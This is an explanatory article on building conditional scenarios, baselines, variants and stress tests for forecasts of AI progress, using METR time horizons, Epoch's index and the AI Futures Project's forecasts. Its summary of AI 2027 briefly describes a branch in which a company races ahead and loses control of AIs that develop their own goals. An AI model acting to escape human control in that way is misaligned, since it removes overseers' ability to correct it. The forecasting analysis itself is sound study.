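# Designing conditional scenarios and stress tests for forecasts of AI progress

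## What is a conditional scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A conditional scenario is an account of what would follow if stated assumptions held. Analysts of artificial intelligence write them because the pace of the field depends on how much computing power companies will buy, how far AI will speed up its own research, whether investors will keep paying and whether governments will step in, and nobody can know these things in advance. A forecaster instead weighs all of these uncertainties together and states how likely the various outcomes are. Both usually end in dates and a chart, and readers regularly mistake one for the other.

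Suppose a family driving to the airport has to reach the terminal by 8:30, and its usual route crosses a bridge. "We have a 90 percent chance of getting there in under 85 minutes" is a forecast. It covers every kind of morning, weighted by how likely the family thinks each one is. "If the bridge is shut, we have an even chance of getting there in under 95 minutes" is a conditional forecast. It covers only mornings when the bridge is shut and includes no estimate of how often that happens. A scenario is a course of events, with or without a probability attached. For example, police close the bridge at 7:00, traffic moves to the ring road, and the family arrives at 8:40.

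To plan, the family also needs a baseline for comparison, which is a seven o'clock start, an open bridge, a dry road and 58 minutes of driving. A variant changes only one of those assumptions, such as starting at half past seven instead. A stress test assumes harsher conditions, such as overnight snow that closes the bridge and slows the ring road, to check whether "seven is early enough" still holds. The family doesn't have to think this is likely, but the test is only useful if the bad conditions could plausibly occur together.

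Imagine a log of a hundred such drives. The most common duration, the mode, might be 52 minutes. Half the drives take less than the median, here 58 minutes, and ninety take less than the 90th percentile, here 85 minutes. The mode is the lowest of the three because a bad morning adds an hour, far more than the five minutes a good one saves. Forecasts of AI milestones often have the same shape, because a milestone that has not yet happened cannot arrive before today but might take decades or never come. The most likely year then falls before the median year, so "most likely 2028" implies less than even odds by 2028.

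The event also needs an exact definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A single story covers only a small part of the probability distribution, even when it follows the most likely path at each step. If a story has five independent details and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten such details, the chance drops to 11 percent. It drops less if the details tend to occur together. Vivid narratives such as AI 2027, a detailed account of a rapid AI takeoff from 2025, therefore need careful reading, because it is easy to mistake a possible outcome for the expected one. In November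 2026, when many people were shortening their timelines, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of superintelligence able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worried that others were treating superintelligence that year as a baseline. Mowshowitz wanted plans that would work whether or not it came in 2027.

### Measures of AI progress

"Faster AI progress" is vague unless it refers to a specific quantity. The oldest of the commonly used quantities is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers seldom publish this number for new models, so the public figures are outside estimates, which soon go out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to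 train.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses four times as much compute, and better algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold. The figure depends on which year's algorithms serve as the reference, so analysts quote its growth rather than a current value. A scenario with training compute as its only input would leave out AI's help with research, which can matter a good deal. METR, a Berkeley organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the developer Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that scores for its models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused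 this, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

METR is better known for the time horizon, which expresses what an AI system can do in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks about eight times each, and fitted a curve to the successes and failures:

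p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

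Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the exercise with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196.5 days over the whole period, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024.

Estimates for single models are much less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the page's task set had too few hard tasks. In November, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom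 America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring about the slope only if a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale, and it seems not to. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. The tenfold step from 3 minutes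 to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Like IQ, it has no natural unit, so its scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch puts the pace of improvement at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

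Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: each doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, has come with a gain of about five points on the index. By that rule, fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule is based on the same models as METR's figure.

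Naam's larger complaint is that both measures overstate what AI does in practice. Naam calculates that on real work inside the companies, models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while horizons extrapolated from the index are 33 to 41 times as long. The exact ratio depends on Naam's own adjustments for unclear assignments and faulty tools. Epoch's own trial supports the broader complaint, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's daily business, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. A scenario that ends in "a time horizon of one month" therefore describes performance on a certain kind of test, and applying it to the workplace requires a further assumption.

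### The same terms applied to AI

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. This forecast is conditional on the trend continuing. They called the extrapolation naive and warned that the trend might change.

We can use the newer figures for a small set of runs. The time to get from a horizon H₀ to a target H is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(H/H₀). Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings.

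| Run | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: trend since 2019 | 196.5 days | February 2028 |
| Variant: trend since 2023 | 130.8 days | June 2027 |
| Variant: trend since 2024 | 88.6 days | January 2027 |
| Stress test: a loss of chip supplies slows the trend | 2 years (invented) | September 2033 |

The conclusion that month-long tasks will be within reach by 2030 holds in three of the runs and fails in the stress test. To turn the table into a forecast, a forecaster would have to estimate the probability of each doubling time, including the many values not in the table, and account for uncertainty about the starting point. Across the 5-to-66-hour interval for the starting point, the June 2027 date shifts to November 2027 at the low end and to July 2026, which has already passed, at the high end.

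### Where scenarios came from

Planners took the word "scenario" from the film industry. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, wrote out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might begin, spread and stop. No one had a record of such wars from which to estimate frequencies, so Kahn used invented cases to make officials think through decisions they preferred to avoid. *The Year 2000* (1967), which Kahn wrote with Anthony Wiener, set a "surprise-free" projection beside several departures from it, an approach already close to a baseline with variants.

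Pierre Wack brought the method into business at Shell in the early 1970s. Shell's managers expected demand to keep growing and oil to stay cheap. Wack's first scenarios set out the obvious uncertainties, and managers could do little with them. His team then asked what would have to be true for the managers' expectations to hold. They found that several improbable things would have to happen at once, including exporting countries continuing to pump more oil than they had reason to sell. When Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973 and the price roughly quadrupled within months, Shell's managers had at least thought about such a situation. The case became famous through Wack's own account, published in 1985, so it is a single success reported by the person responsible for it.

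In 1936 the economist Jan Tinbergen built a system of equations for the Dutch economy and used it to compare how policies such as devaluing the guilder would affect unemployment. Public institutions now routinely make conditional projections. The US Congressional Budget Office projects deficits on the assumption that current law stays in place, and central banks often publish inflation projections that assume a particular path of interest rates.

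### A wider view or a number

Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers saw the world, and a scenario that did so succeeded even if events took another course. A budget office needs a figure that another analyst can reproduce from the same assumptions. A set of scenarios in Wack's tradition therefore fails if it leaves out the surprise that mattered, whereas an economist's estimate fails if it does not follow from the stated condition. The estimate can be checked directly against events only if that condition comes true.

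AI forecasting has inherited both aims. In *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the think tank CFG describes its scenarios as "not predictive" and chose them partly for their relevance to policy. CFG says it left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more to its readers, not because it thought those futures unlikely. The number of its scenarios that end badly therefore reflects how they were selected and is not evidence of how likely bad outcomes are.

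Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment or different diplomacy. They argue that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. People have long disagreed about whether the scenarios themselves should carry probabilities.

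### The parts of a scenario set

Every set of scenarios starts from inputs, the assumptions that the analyst varies. CFG listed 25 candidates and kept nine, choosing them to be as causally independent of one another as possible. Each became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict development. Nine questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers.

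The next component is a model, meaning whatever leads from inputs to results. In the table above, the model is one line of arithmetic. CFG relied on the judgment of its staff, who consulted outside experts. The staff removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as a US-China arms race without automated AI research, and grouped the rest into roughly ten typical futures. Arithmetic is easier to check, but people using judgment can consider factors that nobody has an equation for, such as treaties and rivalries.

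The outputs are the results the analyst reports, such as a date, a growth rate, or a description of the world. They become informative when compared with the baseline. In the table, the faster trend since 2023 brings the one-month horizon forward by about eight months. That difference often varies less than either date, because both runs share the same starting point and some of its error cancels. If the true horizon in February 2026 were anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, the baseline date could vary by two years, but the gap between the two runs would stay between three and eleven months.

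## What should the baseline be?

Analysts compare every variant with the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines what a result such as "two years later" means. They can choose from five main kinds.

### Five kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is a continued trend, where the analyst fits a line to past data and extends it. The gap between a variant and that line shows what a change would do if everything else behind the past trend continued. For example, time horizons grew after 2019 while developers made their training runs several times larger each year, so anyone who extends the horizon trend also assumes that training runs keep growing. A variant in which investment keeps rising would therefore be no different from the baseline, which already includes that rise.

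A forecaster's median date is useful for planning but makes a poor baseline, because the forecaster has already allowed for the events that the variants describe. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone around 2028 if chip supplies hold and around 2033 if they fail, give or take two years in each case, and puts the chance of failure at 30 percent. The overall median is about 2029. Measured from that date, a failure of chip supplies seems to delay the milestone by four years, although the forecaster expects a delay of five. The median date also doesn't come with a description of the world, including whether chip supplies held.

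Writers of narratives usually choose, at each step, whatever seems most likely to happen next. This gives a coherent story, but it tends to run fast. If a story has five steps, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking six months and otherwise takes eighteen, the writer will give every step six months, and the story will last 30 months. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all five are quick is only 8 percent, and the most likely total is 54 months, with two slow steps. Part of the gap between such a story and a slower variant therefore comes from how the writer built the story.

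Budget and energy analysts assume that the law stays as it is, even when they expect it to change. In June 2025 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Senate tax bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law, under which many of the 2017 tax cuts were about to expire. Senate Republicans preferred to compare the bill with current policy, which assumed that the expiring cuts would continue, and by that comparison it reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion. Both figures were correct, but they measured the bill against different baselines. For AI, a current-policy baseline would assume that today's export controls on chips remain and that there is still no binding treaty. The difference between that baseline and a scenario with a new rule would show the rule's effect.

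Economists often want to measure the whole effect of AI, so a 2026 economic paper from Anthropic uses a world without further AI as its counterfactual. The gap from that baseline is AI's entire contribution, but nobody will ever observe the baseline itself. Forecasters of AI progress use the same idea when they ask how fast research would go without AI. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, used to approximate this human-only pace with the current pace of research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped doing this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because AI had begun to speed up research noticeably, and the approximation would have made their predictions too early.

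For a set of variants that each change one thing, the best baseline is usually a continued trend or current policy, because the analyst can write either one down as a list of inputs and then change one item. A most likely path also comes with such a list, so it can work too, as long as readers know that it shows events happening earlier than they probably will.

### Which years of data?

A trend baseline also depends on which years it includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time over three periods, for both the original set of 170 tasks and a newer set of 228.

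| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in two years at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | about 300-fold |

After two years, the horizon on the fastest of these baselines is 23 times as long as on the slowest. Progress at half the rate seen since 2024 would still be faster than the trend since 2019, so it could count as a slowdown in one set of scenarios and an acceleration in another.

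Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper. METR lowered its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers them an improvement.

A trend fitted over a long window averages over years in which different things drove progress, while one fitted over a short window includes few models, so a couple of odd measurements can change its slope a lot. *METR Time Horizons* notes that when METR first suggested in 2025 that progress had sped up, it had only six data points for the faster trend. The evidence for a speed-up has grown stronger since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four capability measures had sped up compared with a single trend fitted from 2023.

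When it is unclear which of two trends will continue, running each as a separate scenario is more informative than averaging them into one baseline. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back at figures written in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026. Nobody could tell then whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose numbers halfway between that pace and the earlier, slower one. Progress stayed at the faster pace, and about half of the figures were too slow. Averaging two trends can be a sensible hedge in a forecast, but in a scenario set it produces a baseline that matches neither trend.

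A total can speed up although none of its parts does, so it's safer to extend each part and add them up than to extend the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. In an invented example, one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. An analyst who extends that acceleration will overshoot, because the total can never grow more than tenfold a year unless one of the companies speeds up.

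### Unstated conditions, dates and versions

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Readers who repeat the date usually drop the condition, but a slowdown is a real possibility. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for all leading developers to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, The Indian Express reported. Suppose the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown, and there is a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that delays it past the end of that year. The overall chance for 2027 is then 40 percent, so the takeover would probably come later.

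The group had been unclear about this. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that some of its forecasters were assuming no such delays. Anyone who compared two of its forecasters' estimates before August 2026 may therefore have been comparing forecasts made under different conditions. Since then, all of the group's forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

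The meanings of "current law" and "the current trend" also change from month to month. The US Energy Information Administration published its *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* in April 2025 with a reference case based on laws and regulations as of December 2024, before a new administration began repealing some of them. In March 2026 METR corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its time horizons, so a "METR trend" copied in February may not match the one on the same page in April. A usable description gives the measure, years, version and date, for example "METR 50% horizon, models since 2023, task set 1.1, data to January 2026". The AI Futures Project labels each author's forecast with a name and date, so readers can look up what Kokotajlo believed on August 16.

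### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the first clumsy AI agents in mid-2025 through the automation of coding in early 2026 and a Chinese national effort to catch up later that year. During 2027 the company's AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into one branch where the company races on and loses control of its AI, and another where it slows down and keeps control.

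*AI 2027* supports its narrative with numerical forecasts in the appendices, but its authors never thought every detail likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls assigning a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the story's account of the goals the AIs develop. The timetable was also faster than the authors' median. The model behind the story had a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and therefore put the median at 2030.

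The main advantage of using the AI 2027 story as a baseline is that people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 percent. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75 percent by July, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

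This average covers very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of AI 2027's published curve, but that curve contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve.

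The grade also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo's preferred averages, taken over categories of prediction, gave 58 to 66 percent, while single predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. In August the group also removed old predictions from the evaluation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench result had fallen far short, and this would tend to raise the grade. The rise from 65 percent to a range of 70 to 90 percent is therefore weaker evidence of faster progress than it appears.

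Dividing the story's timeline by a grade of this kind gives a date. The story's final leap begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. The leap ends 32 months after publication in the story, which becomes about 49 months, or May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the same range, late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly in future, whereas the simple division assumes that both keep growing as before.

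### How other forecasts have fared

AI 2027 overestimated the pace of AI progress, while most other forecasts of the same period underestimated it. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

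Todd's formal forecasts, made from August 2025, underestimated the pace of progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd expected a best score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but the best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. But forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now were right.

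Naam reaches almost the opposite verdict from Todd by measuring the 80% time horizon on real research work inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, it grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would imply. Both verdicts can be true, because Todd mostly scored benchmarks and revenue, and the same baseline can be too slow for test scores but too fast for office work.

An older baseline seems to have had a sound structure but at least one wrong number. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report estimated how much effective compute a human-level AI would need, using comparisons such as the computing power of the brain. It then divided the remaining distance by the growth rate of effective compute, which gave a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that nearly all of the contested premises have held up and that the date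 now looks about twenty years late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's help with research to the calculation, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, still late by current views. If the estimates of the distance were about right, as the article suggests, the growth rate is the most likely source of the error.

### METR's estimate and what forecasters changed

METR investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. In its November 5 report, METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the speedup was really 1.3x or 3x. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty.

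"Twice as fast" is a comparison with a baseline, and METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The ratio also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's was 1.9 because it included models that the company had not released. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models only, a reader could still have argued that progress had jumped once in the spring and otherwise kept the same pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's staff disagreed on some points. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good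 deal on trust.

Even so, the figure was far above what most forecasters had assumed. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the report, estimated a speed-up of 1.6 for engineering work but only 1.15 to 1.2 for AI progress as a whole. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only part of progress.

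In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's numbers as a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress due to AI. (Eighty percent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Their AI Futures Model simulates how AI's help with research feeds back into progress. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new figure was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August the speed-up of software research had lagged behind that scenario far more than the other measures had.

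Suppose a reader had given the model a 90 percent chance of being roughly right and a faster alternative a 10 percent chance. If the observed speed-up had a 4 percent chance under the model and a 40 percent chance under the alternative, the reader should now trust the two about equally, since 0.9 × 0.04 is 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.4 is 0.04. This calculation assumes METR's central estimate is correct. If the true acceleration were 1.3, AI's share would be about 1.23, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

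The forecasters had last published full ranges in August, for an "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates:

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
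| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In November they forecast a harder milestone, an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary as well, and all of them thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Halstead's August median for the easier milestone had been January 2029, so that forecast also moved earlier by more than a year.

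The group changed its forecasts before repairing the model. It kept the model's structure and settings, filtered the runs to match METR's estimate, and compared the result with several simple extrapolations. One extended the recent growth of AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gave July or September 2027. Another extended staff reports of their own productivity and gave mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but several use data from Anthropic, so their agreement can't rule out that Anthropic is unusual. The group listed possible reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

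Others updated their views less. Zvi made only minor changes because the developers' statements had pointed the same way for months, and Todd had already switched to the faster trend by the end of 2025.

### Revise the baseline or add a variant?

An analyst should revise the baseline when new information shows that it is wrong about the present. For example, if AI already makes progress at the leading developer 1.7 times as fast, a baseline that starts from 1.2 needs correcting. Adding a "fast research" variant instead would leave the error in the baseline, and so in every comparison with it. Corrected data and new task sets are reasons to revise the baseline too, because they can also show that its starting point is wrong.

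News about decisions people have not yet made belongs in a variant. Amodei's appeal in September bound nobody, so an analyst would have modelled a slowdown as a departure from the baseline. Budget offices similarly estimate a bill's effect against current law, then include the bill in the next baseline once it becomes law.

A striking but uncertain measurement, such as METR's, is the hard case. An analyst who is half convinced by it can keep the old baseline for one more round, run METR's figure as a variant, and write down what evidence would settle the question, such as similar data from a second developer. Writing this down in advance matters because people are slow to give up a baseline they have defended in public. Zvi complained that many of those who changed their timelines in November should have done so months earlier. Small revisions on a fixed schedule make it less likely that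 a large change will depend on one report.

After revising the baseline, the analyst has to rerun every variant, because comparing a new variant with an old baseline mixes the effects of two changes. The old version should stay available so that others can grade it. It also helps to revise in steps, first putting the new data into the old model and then changing the model one part at a time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added the time needed to retrain a model with better algorithms, which slowed the final leap to superintelligence in its forecast, while Lifland raised the assumed growth of AI's research taste, which sped it up. Overall, the group's dates moved only slightly, so a reader who saw only the dates would have missed these changes.

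## How do you change one assumption and leave the rest alone?

In one-at-a-time variation, modellers create a variant by changing one assumption and keeping the rest fixed. The method's main weakness is that assumptions about AI often depend on each other. But single changes are much easier to understand than joint ones, and most analysts start with them.

### From a forecast to a variant

The analyst begins by writing the forecast as a function of its inputs. For a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon, the inputs are the starting horizon and the doubling time, and the function multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings needed. People who forecast by judgment, without an equation, can list the assumptions behind a date, such as "chip supplies hold", and ask what the date would be if one of them were false.

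The next step is to choose an input and find a reason to give it a different value. "Suppose OpenAI's computing budget grows as OpenAI projects" rests on a document that readers can check and dispute, while "Suppose progress is half as fast" gives no reason for its number. The new assumption is often a series of values over several years, because budgets and supply chains seldom change overnight.

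Then the analyst reruns the model, keeping the other inputs fixed but updating anything calculated from the changed input. If the model uses random draws, both versions should use the same ones. If the simulated dates have a standard deviation of three years, the medians of two batches of 1,000 runs with separate draws will typically differ by several weeks through chance alone, which would hide a real effect of a few days.

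The last step is to report the difference from the baseline, and the choice of baseline matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out two scenarios for the coming decade, with training compute growing 2.5-fold a year in both. Algorithmic efficiency doubles each year in the moderate scenario but grows eightfold a year in the rapid one, because AI helps with software research. The gap between the scenarios is therefore the effect of that feedback loop. Comparing the rapid scenario with current rates, which the paper also lists, would mix two changes, because training compute currently grows 4.5-fold a year.

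The size of the gap also depends on which output you compare. After ten years, algorithmic efficiency is a million times higher in the rapid scenario than in the moderate one. But AI research effort grows at least 300 times as fast as human research effort in the moderate scenario and at least 1,000 times as fast in the rapid one, so that gap looks only about threefold.

### Equally plausible changes and the tornado chart

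To find out which input matters most, an analyst varies them one at a time and compares the results. It's better to set each input to equally plausible values, such as its 10th and 90th percentiles, than to change every input by the same percentage, because a 10 percent error is large for some quantities and trivial for others. The analyst thinks the true value has a one in ten chance of being below the 10th percentile and the same chance of being above the 90th.

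The baseline assumes that the trend since 2023 continues from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, with no pause in development. The horizon then takes about 16 months to reach one month. The percentiles below are invented.

| Input | Baseline | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Months to a one-month horizon | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 131 days | 90 days | 200 days | 11 to 25 | 14 months |
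| Starting horizon | 12 hours | 6 hours | 30 hours | 21 to 11 | 10 months |
| Pause in development | none | none | 6 months | 16 to 22 | 6 months |

A tornado chart shows each row as a horizontal bar on a common scale, with a vertical line at the baseline. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its name. They needn't be symmetrical about the baseline. For example, the bar for a pause extends only to the right.

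If the analyst had changed every input by 10 percent either way, the bar for the doubling time would be 3.3 months long and the bar for the starting horizon 1.2 months. The starting horizon would look about a third as important as the doubling time, although its uncertainty matters almost three-quarters as much. The pause would disappear from the chart, because its baseline value is zero and a 10 percent change would leave it at zero.

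A ranking applies only to the result it was calculated for. For a 40-hour horizon, or one working week, the doubling time's bar shrinks to 6 months because fewer doublings remain and their speed matters less. The starting horizon's bar stays at 10 months and moves to the top. The ranking also depends on how accurate the percentiles are. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and if the analyst is overconfident about an input, it will look less important than it is.

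### Slower growth in computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, changed one input, the growth of computing power, and traced its effect on the time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. A · C is therefore effective compute, which F turns into a time horizon. In the second equation, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much more progress they get from more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

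According to the first equation, the horizon's growth rate is γ times the sum of the growth rates of A and C. Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experimental compute grows quickly, this ratio rises and algorithmic progress speeds up, until A is growing fast enough to hold the ratio steady. That happens when β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of E, so algorithms end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, then

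growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Horizons and compute had both grown at constant rates since 2019, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. The formula ignores the adjustment period, which Whitfill and colleagues expect to last only months while compute is growing this fast.

In this model, algorithmic progress depends on compute growth, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. An analyst who halved compute growth but kept algorithms improving at the old rate could also say that they had changed only compute. Using Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, that analyst would find that horizon growth fell by about a quarter.

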